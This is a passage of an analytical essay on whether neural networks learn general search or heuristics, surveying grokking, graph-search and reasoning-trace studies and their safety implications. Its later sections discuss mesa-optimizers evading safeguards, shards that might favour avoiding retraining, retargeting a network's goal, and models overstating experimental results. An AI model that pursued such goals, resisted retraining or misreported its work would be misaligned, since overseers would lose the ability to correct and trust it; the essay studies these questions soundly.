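How much a model backtracks also depends on the subject. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts written reasoning into tree diagrams. In its examples from one DeepSeek model, a mathematics solution goes deeper through repeated backtracking, while a programming solution has many parallel branches that the model doesn't follow up. An answer to a general knowledge question hardly branches. The model may search mainly when its first idea isn't enough, or it may have learned a different style of writing for each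 subject.

More backtracking is not necessarily better. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyzes 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 60 problems from a mathematics competition. Incorrect attempts contained more revisions than correct ones and more often had bursts of revision late in the text. Repeated changes of direction may cause errors, or a model may change direction more often when it is already stuck.

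### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about written reasoning concerned puzzles whose size researchers could control. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on such puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

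On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less, although most were still well below their output limit. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later, as we would expect from a search that tests and rejects candidates. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

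Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with a comment that the model Claude Opus mostly wrote. It makes three main objections:

- Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to share a small boat, had no solution when there were six or more pairs.
- The models sometimes stopped writing out moves on purpose, with remarks about keeping the answer short.
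- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the test included few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The limit on output length also can't explain the collapse by itself. Lawsen estimates that the models had enough room to write out solutions for about 12 disks, but concedes that most of them failed before 9.

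The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of search, whichever side is right. A short, well-known procedure determines every move, so the solver never has to compare alternatives. A model may only need to remember that procedure to write a program for it, but to write out the moves it must carry out the procedure without error. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time, and never corrects an error, would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73 percent of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8 percent of the time. Unreliable execution would also explain why providing the algorithm made no difference.

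River crossing requires more exploration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error there after about four moves, but it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. If so, the models' written search depended on familiar steps, as we would expect if it relied on learned heuristics.

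### Open problems, new methods and easy questions

Those were models from early 2025, and systems in 2026 can do far more. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI.

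No training text contained these solutions, so whole systems can now solve the kind of novel problem that the argument for general-purpose search relies on. A model given a single prompt has to work out the steps without human guidance. These results make it hard to argue that language models only repeat stored answers.

The results reveal much less about a single forward pass. A model that writes 100,000 tokens about a problem runs its network about 100,000 times. Each pass might compare several lines of argument internally, or it might use heuristics to add one plausible step to a search that exists only in the text, and either process could produce the same proof. The search doesn't have to be systematic, because one successful attempt is enough and a proof checker can reject the others. OpenAI's model made progress on about one problem in eleven, which is compatible with a search that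 often misses solutions. The interpretability studies of rhyme and path-finding can't show which process the model uses, because they tested much weaker models on much easier tasks.

A search also depends on how much it costs to test each candidate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

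The contrast with mathematics may arise partly because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and exactly, while testing a training method takes an expensive experiment with a noisy result. The models may also have failed to propose the right idea, in which case more testing would not have helped. Either explanation fits a system that combines learned heuristics with search, so the failure is not evidence that the models can't search.

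Strong systems also make mistakes on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions, based on ones that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try.

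Narrow heuristics that fit one version of a question but not another would cause failures on close variants. But occasional random errors could cause similar failures, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would answer five questions in a row correctly only 86 percent of the time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to check whether a model keeps failing on the same variants. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. If a model misreads a picture, a longer search will usually start from the same mistake.

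## Whether scale and longer training replace heuristics with general algorithms

Researchers usually examine a network once, after its training is over. The heuristics they find might only be a stage that a larger network, or the same network with more training, would leave behind. Three outcomes are possible:

- **Replacement:** a general algorithm takes over, and the heuristics stop mattering.
- **Coexistence:** the network learns the algorithm, but heuristics still influence its answers.
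- **Refinement:** the network keeps relying on heuristics, which become more numerous or more accurate.

All three can produce the same rise in accuracy, so test scores alone can't distinguish them.

### Grokking in modular addition

The clearest case of a general algorithm replacing heuristics comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 30 is 17. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for such operations and tested them on the rest. Given half the table for division modulo 97, a network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. It barely generalized before step 100,000, and it took almost a million steps to do as well on the entries it hadn't seen. They called this delayed improvement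 grokking.

The delay between fitting the training examples and predicting the hidden entries depends on the amount of data. With larger training sets, accuracy on both rose roughly together. The network never generalized on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer learns about addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It places each number on several circles and adds the angles, much like the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark later described in language models. Its score for a candidate answer c to a + b is approximately a weighted sum of

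cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1. For 100 + 30, the cosines for the wrong answer 18 are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2 if the weights are equal. Ablating any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while ablating everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent. By the end of training, the network relied almost entirely on this algorithm.

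Nanda and colleagues then used the same ablations on earlier versions of the network and found three phases. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

1. **Memorization, epochs 0 to 1,400.** The network learns the training answers without using the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Ablating the five frequencies does more and more damage to the training answers, so the network is gradually switching to the algorithm. Its loss on hidden pairs hardly changes.
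3. **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network sheds the memorized answers, and its loss on hidden pairs suddenly falls.

The algorithm had therefore been forming for about 8,000 epochs before it showed in test results. If general-purpose search developed the same way, the sudden gain in capabilities that Wentworth forecasts could follow a long period of hidden progress.

### Why training can favor the general solution

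Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Training minimizes

loss on the answers + (α/2) · (sum of the squared weights).

The second term, weight decay, penalizes large weights, and α sets its strength. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. The network memorizes first, and training then lowers the total loss by shifting weight to the general circuit.

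A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general circuit already handles new examples. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on small datasets and the general circuit on large ones, with a critical size in between. This implies that a network that has generalized could revert to memorizing if it were trained further on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues continued training networks that answered every hidden pair correctly, using only part of the data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final result. They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six generalized only partially, including one with 83 percent accuracy on hidden pairs, probably because both circuits remained active.

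Varma and colleagues predicted the reversion before they observed it, which makes their explanation more convincing. But weight decay can't be the whole cause, because Power and colleagues' million-step example used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) instead explain grokking by a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights, and they produced grokking in models trained on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023) found it even in linear regression, so delayed generalization alone is not evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm.

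These results bear on the dispute over whether training favors compact solutions. In modular addition, pressure toward small weights favors a general procedure over a table of answers, much as Lucius Bushnaq suggested. Heuristics are harder to replace than a table. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation requires that no circuits fall between the memorizing and the general ones, and that realistic tasks probably have many. Heuristics are intermediate circuits of this kind. A rule about last digits, for example, applies to any number of sums without needing extra weight for each new one. A search procedure would replace heuristics only if it needed less total weight for the same accuracy and if training could build it gradually.

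### Larger transformers and graph search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can teach a transformer a search procedure. The networks received a shuffled list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and had to output the next point on a path to the goal. A problem's difficulty is roughly the number of steps a network must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In randomly generated graphs this is usually one or two, so the researchers also created a balanced training set in which every number of steps up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help.

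A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million balanced examples with up to 41 nodes was almost perfect on every kind of test graph. A transformer with the same architecture trained on random graphs had low accuracy on problems that required looking five steps ahead, although its training data included some of these problems.

In the successful network, each point's internal representation stores a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the distance covered can double each time, whereas the marking procedure in the earlier grid example advanced only one step per layer. The network explores many routes at once and accepts any goal in the graph, which makes it another search built for a single domain. It does not always merge the largest sets available, which limits its reach. A version trained on depths up to 12 also solved problems of depth 13 and 14, but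 none deeper.

Scale did not make this procedure easier to learn. The researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per network. As the maximum increased, the share of networks that learned the task fell nearly to zero. They then fixed the maximum at 31 points and varied network size. Larger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training the full solution required. Letting networks write out a search step by step reduced the number of layers required, but they still struggled with larger graphs. Larger networks learned this version from fewer examples but needed more total computation.

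Transformers can represent an algorithm for graph connectivity, so the obstacle seems to be learning it. According to theoretical work cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the number of layers needed to represent it grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. The apparent difficulty of learning the algorithm supports Hubinger and colleagues' concern that training may not find a search procedure even where one would help.

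Saparov and colleagues go too far in concluding that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training. Their networks were tiny, and they acknowledge that much larger ones, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, might succeed. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which they didn't test, has since produced models that explore and backtrack in text. Their result about training data probably applies more widely. Ordinary text may resemble their random graphs, where looking a few steps ahead usually works and learning more would do little to reduce the training loss.

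### Comparing facts and combining them

Even when long training produces a general circuit, the circuit may not handle every new case. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. One task was composition, which means combining two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", to give the birth year of Barack's wife. The training data included all 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, but the researchers left 5 percent of the facts out of every training example that combined two facts.

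After about 14,000 steps, the network got almost all of its training examples right, but at most 9 percent of new combinations of the facts that weren't held out. After around 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these new combinations right. But its accuracy on combinations of the held-out facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle), and its upper layers look up the second (Michelle's birth year), so each set of layers needs its own copy of the facts. The upper layers had learned only facts that served as the second step in some training example, so they lacked the held-out ones. As a result, the network couldn't apply a correct general procedure to facts it had already learned.

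The other task was to compare two entities, for example by age. The network again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with held-out facts. It looks up both ages in parallel in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

The mix of training data mattered more than the amount. The main composition experiment used 7.2 combined examples for every fact available for combining. Memorizing everything would mean storing about 314,000 items, while the general circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 percent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up generalization relative to memorization, and larger networks showed the same pattern of success and failure.

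Long training let a network solve a harder comparison task by looking up values, although the task seems to require search. The network never saw certain entities' ages, only how they compared with those of other entities, and had to compare two of these entities. The answer could be worked out by linking several facts, but the network had inferred most of the missing ages during training, so it only had to look them up and compare them. It scored 99.3 percent. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the facts as text, scored at most 37.3 percent on a question with three possible answers.

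Other experiments give weaker evidence that longer training replaces heuristics with general algorithms. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. These networks followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, so grokking mainly fitted memorized facts into an existing structure. This is closer to refinement than to the replacement that Wang and colleagues describe, though the difference in architecture may explain the different result. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer reached about 98 percent accuracy on familiar additions and subtractions but stayed at 0 percent on held-out cases despite prolonged training.

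### Perfect outputs from a disordered network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with nearly identical outputs. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, and together the pixels form a picture of a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

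The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left-right symmetry from its early layers on, and changing one weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones.

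Kumar and colleagues see signs of the same problem in language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have learned a single procedure for counting, or it may have enough separate ones to cover all the common cases. They acknowledge that GPT-4's answers can't show which it learned.

The skull experiment is an extreme case because a network that has to draw only one picture gains nothing by representing symmetry. Drawing each half separately earns the same score. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls to see whether the representation becomes unified. Gradient descent is also not the only possible cause, since Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm also produced more bloated networks when researchers used it to reproduce a fixed image without people choosing along the way.

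Later studies have tested how general the effect is. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with AI models that judge images. The one skull network it examined was less fractured than the trained network but not neatly organized. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second training objective that rewards regular internal patterns. This work shows that perfect performance doesn't require a compact solution, but it concerns pictures, so it isn't evidence about search.

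### One ability across model sizes and checkpoints

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, studied multiplication in seven Qwen2.5 models and concluded that larger models shift from memorization to an algorithm. The table shows results for four of them on every product of two numbers from 1 to 99.

| Parameters | Correct | Correlation between a problem's frequency in web text and a correct answer | Errors off by 10, 20, … or 100 |
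|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0.27 | 58% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 0.07 | 87% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 0.04 | 90% |

Part of the fall in correlation is a statistical artifact, because when a model makes few errors, they can correlate only weakly with frequency. If every problem had a different frequency, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. The measured correlation therefore fell from about 31 to 18 percent of its maximum, a much smaller change than the one in the table.

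When a model's error is a multiple of 10, the last digit of its answer is right. Sato takes such errors as a sign of something like long multiplication, but a model would also make them if it combined a rule for the last digit with a poor estimate of the answer's size, as GPT-J seems to do in addition. Sato's results show that larger models depend less on having seen a particular problem, but better heuristics could explain this as well as an algorithm could.

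Studies of models' internals suggest that scale and longer training refine heuristics rather than replace them. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B relied mainly on heuristics for arithmetic at every checkpoint they examined, and that Llama3-70B used the same kind of mechanism as Llama3-8B. Naganna and colleagues found consistent patterns of heuristics in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These studies don't cover the largest recent models, which might calculate differently.

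Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten training checkpoints of OLMoE. This language model has 7 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, then matched them with similar benchmark questions. The model improved on the questions after its loss on the matching texts had settled. The improvement came at different times for different groups, with longer delays for texts that took longer to learn.

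The sharp improvements are partly a product of the method. Li and colleagues also grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's performance had to rise at about that time. Their evidence from inside the model is more informative. Even after the loss had settled, different texts increasingly took similar paths through the experts. This suggests that the model came to use more of the same computation for different texts, but that shared computation could be an algorithm or widely useful heuristics.

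### Where each outcome has appeared

| Ability and network | Outcome | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, small transformers | Replacement of memorized answers by an algorithm; sometimes coexistence near the critical dataset size | One simple task and repeated passes over the same data |
| Combining and comparing facts, small transformers | Replacement of memorized answers by a general circuit | Combining fails for facts that the network never saw combined |
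| Chess, Leela | Coexistence of look-ahead and heuristics | Evidence comes from the finished network |
| Paths in trees, Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer | Coexistence of backward chaining and a heuristic for harder cases | Evidence comes from the finished network |
| Arithmetic, Pythia and Llama | Refinement | Models of up to 70 billion parameters, answering in one step |
| Multiplication, Qwen2.5 | Replacement or refinement | Evidence from outputs only |
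| Benchmark questions, OLMoE | Replacement or refinement | Shared paths don't identify an algorithm |

In the clear cases of replacement, a general circuit replaced memorized answers, which take up more capacity with every new example. Useful heuristics don't grow this way, so grokking is only weak evidence that more training would remove them. Replacement also took many passes over a small dataset, whereas language models are trained on most of their text about once. Heuristics and a general algorithm are more likely to coexist when the network has spare capacity and the heuristics are usually right, as with Leela's preference for safe moves.

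## Whether networks built from heuristics are safer

If large networks keep relying on heuristics even after long training, they might be safer than networks that learn general-purpose search, because many arguments about dangerous AI assume a system that plans toward a single goal. A fair comparison requires systems of equal ability, since a network that can't do much is safer for that reason alone.

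### Why heuristics might fail less badly

Suppose the programs that crossed the grid have a wrong goal, and people add walls to keep them away from it. A* will find any gap in the walls, while a rule of thumb will stop in the first dead end. People worry about mesa-optimizers for a similar reason, because a capable planner with a wrong goal could get around safeguards its developers thought were sufficient. A bag of heuristics has no single goal to pursue this way, so in an unfamiliar situation it is more likely to do something useless.

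Mistakes in a network built from heuristics should also be more local than mistakes in a general-purpose search, where a wrong goal affects every plan. A bad heuristic matters only when the features it responds to are present, and even then other heuristics may outweigh it.

Vendrov suggested in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that, at a fixed level of capability, search is more brittle and more likely to "mis-generalize catastrophically". He presented this as an intuition and said it was unclear how true it was. He thought that in the limit of capability, systems could be lethal with or without search.

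He also questioned whether a short, readable program is safer than a large trained network. His example was a simple procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 26, it reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Vendrov speculated that an agent trained from start to finish by gradient descent might be safer than an AI tool that writes code, because the code would reflect human programmers' preference for explicit search with simple objectives.

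The attacks on KataGo are a reason not to rely on either argument. Misjudging encircled groups is a local failure, but an opponent who knows about it can cause it in almost every game.

### The forecast of a sudden gain

Another reason to prefer networks built from heuristics is that their abilities might grow more gradually. *What's General-Purpose Search* ends by suggesting that a system's general capability could increase rapidly if it suddenly learns general-purpose search, "especially if many general-purpose heuristics are learned first". On Wentworth's reasoning, the earlier heuristics matter because, if they depend more on the environment than on the goal, a new search procedure could immediately use all of them for goals the network had never pursued. Safety tests run shortly before the change would then underestimate what the system could do.

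If this forecast is right, a large collection of heuristics offers little reassurance, because it would make the eventual jump bigger. There is little evidence for such a jump. In grokking, a general algorithm can replace memorized answers, but nobody has observed this process producing general-purpose search, and the small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained had trouble learning even to search graphs.

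A network without internal search could also suddenly gain ability when someone runs it inside a search program. Tree search, for example, makes Leela's networks much stronger at chess without further training. Developers who want to avoid surprises therefore have to test the whole system, including any search program that uses the network and any extra time it gets to write out its reasoning.

### Harm and persistent goals without search

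Causing harm requires competence, but not necessarily search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer reached grandmaster level in fast chess without tree search during play. Vendrov says that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, plays very well but probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. A network that had learned enough heuristics for breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it didn't compare plans.

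Heuristics can also make a network pursue a goal persistently. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which can try out candidates and reject the bad ones, from control, which has one attempt and must correct its course along the way. A guided missile is a control system. It may never compare two routes, but it keeps following its target as the target turns. Vendrov, whose argument against inner search does not rule out networks that work this way, added that the difference between selection and control shrinks as search becomes more efficient, because a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option.

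Shard theory, which Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, describes how goals might grow out of heuristics. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so groups of heuristics form around things that accompanied reward. Each group, called a shard, becomes active in certain contexts and pushes decisions toward the thing it formed around. A person might have one shard that favors sweets and another that favors health, and the first might have more influence near a bakery. A network like this would have several partial goals, which could make it less single-minded. But several shards might still favor the same harmful plan, such as avoiding retraining that would weaken them all.

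Wentworth thought researchers could probably rule out a collection of computations that activate in different situations and steer toward whatever brought reward in the past. He argued that an explicit search with a simple objective would be much more compact. His argument depends on the premise that training favors compact programs, which is one of the weaker parts of his case for search.

A collection of heuristics may also be harder to correct than a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues could not match every important arithmetic neuron to a rule, and each defense researchers tried for KataGo left it vulnerable to new attacks. A fault in a general procedure can affect every case that uses it, but a single repair should then help in all of them.

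### Retargeting the search

That possibility is why some safety researchers hope that networks do contain search. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". It would have three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find its retargetable search process.
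3. Connect that concept to the goal input of the search.

The strategy assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and that its search accepts different goals. If it worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, which is how to make a system's internal goal match the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, which is the outer alignment problem.

Wentworth did not consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers might have to express the target by combining the AI's own concepts, and retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a harmful goal could take hold. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that the first step could be difficult because an AI's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy. Wentworth also noted that if networks have no retargetable search,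 they might not be very dangerous. That would follow only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which is disputed.

In the comments on his essay, Wentworth had a detailed exchange with Rohin Shah, who preferred other safety methods, partly because even weak interpretability tools could improve them. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that the other was thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody had located the other's goal.

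Evan Murphy, another participant, asked Shah why he doubted that future systems would be mesa-optimizers. Shah replied that retargetable search is a very specific account of how intelligence works, and that he found the arguments for it weak. He also argued that search is inefficient, since a model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares far fewer, most of the work is proposing them, and changing the goal it uses to compare plans might not change which ones it proposes.

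Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and that relaxation can generate new heuristics for a new goal. Shah then separated two possible designs:

- **The whole AI is one A* search.** It has a single fixed goal, so Shah expected training to fill it with heuristics that work only for that goal.
- **The AI uses search as a subroutine.** Another part of the system chooses subgoals and passes them to the search. Shah thought the main safety problem would then lie in the part that chooses.

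Wentworth had something like the second design in mind. He proposed changing only the top-level goal and letting the search set its own subgoals. Shah asked why training would not already have fixed the top-level goal to "reward" if a fixed goal worked so well. Wentworth answered that the search has to accept many goals because it calls itself on subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a network. He still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search playing a smaller role.

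Shah doubted that anyone could retarget the search in an adult's brain, even if they could read and edit it. Wentworth thought this would basically work but produce someone very unlike a normal person, because most people act on stored habits most of the time. His concession weakens the analogy between human flexibility and a network that searches constantly.

Another commenter argued that an AI retargeted to human values might lose to AIs that kept the goals their heuristics were built for. Stockfish, for example, can in principle search for ways to reach any goal, but its heuristics estimate the chance of winning. If someone gave it a new goal concerning its number of pawns, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Someone replied that the most dangerous systems will be those that generalize well, and that with good enough tools people could retarget all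 of them. The retargeted systems might then pursue human values well enough, even if inefficiently.

The Stockfish objection seems strong for narrow systems, and Tamassia and Böhmer's results on altered mazes support it. For a general system, the outcome depends on whether Wentworth is right that most useful heuristics serve many goals.

### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a small experiment in editing a network's goal. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

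In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, the network reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach it. The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for path length. The behavior in this study, which Turner supervised, resembles the shifting influence of shards.

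About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11 percent. The researchers then raised one of the 32,768 values at that stage, and the network often moved toward the part of the maze corresponding to that value.

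The researchers measured how well they could steer the network to each square by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move averages rather than success rates, and a network with a probability of 0.695 at every move would follow a ten-move path without a detour less than 3 percent of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the researchers had missed some of the circuits that track it.

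Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding that difference did not make it more likely. A similar edit could make the network more likely to go to the corner, but not less likely.

The experiment supports part of Wentworth's plan, since researchers found a representation of a goal and redirected the network's behavior by changing it. But they did not show that the network searches, so retargeting may not require search. They changed only the location the network moved toward, not the type of goal it had, and it still tended to go to the corner. In a network with several goals, replacing one could leave a harmful one in place. The planner that Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban has a related limit, because its goal is part of the planning procedure.

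### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A claim that capable AIs will fail incoherently has had its most direct test in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The researchers call variance divided by error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

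For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. If a task has two tests, a model that always passes the first and always fails the second has an error of 0.5 and an incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time also has an error of 0.5, but half of that error is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer tasks are often harder, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. Even this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because some questions may have several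 wrong answers that seem plausible only after a long argument.

Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate an optimizer that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The optimizer follows a slope without comparing alternatives, so this is weak evidence about search in the narrow sense.

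Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. With E answers, variance falls to 1/E of its original value while bias stays the same. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.13, and most of the remaining error is bias. An agent can't use this method for actions that are irreversible, such as deleting a file.

In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

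The LessWrong user RobertM criticized this conclusion in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The measure does not account for how often a model fails, so a superhuman system with tiny errors could count as very incoherent. In the two-test example, if the second model improved until it passed each test 90 percent of the time, its error would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. RobertM also pointed out that larger Gemma3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions, and saw no basis for extending results from such models to superintelligence.

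One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for a hasty blog post but defended the study. He argued that a system with inconsistent errors would be less dangerous because copies of it would not all pursue the same wrong goal. He also argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The finding about longer tasks holds up against most of the criticism. The prediction about superintelligence has much less support, because a system that rarely fails could still do great damage if its few consistent errors involved pursuing the wrong goal.

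We also can't conclude from the study whether heuristics are safer, because inconsistent errors don't imply heuristics. KataGo's network consistently misjudges encircled groups, and Leela's preference for safe moves predictably overrides correct solutions. But a model that searches by writing may explore different branches on each attempt and so make different mistakes. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* proposes repeating the important safety information just before the model acts, as a more informative test for long tasks. If the model's behavior improves, it probably lost track of the information and did not have a wrong goal.

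### Which conclusions depend on the mechanism

| Safety conclusion | Does it depend on the mechanism? |
|---|---|
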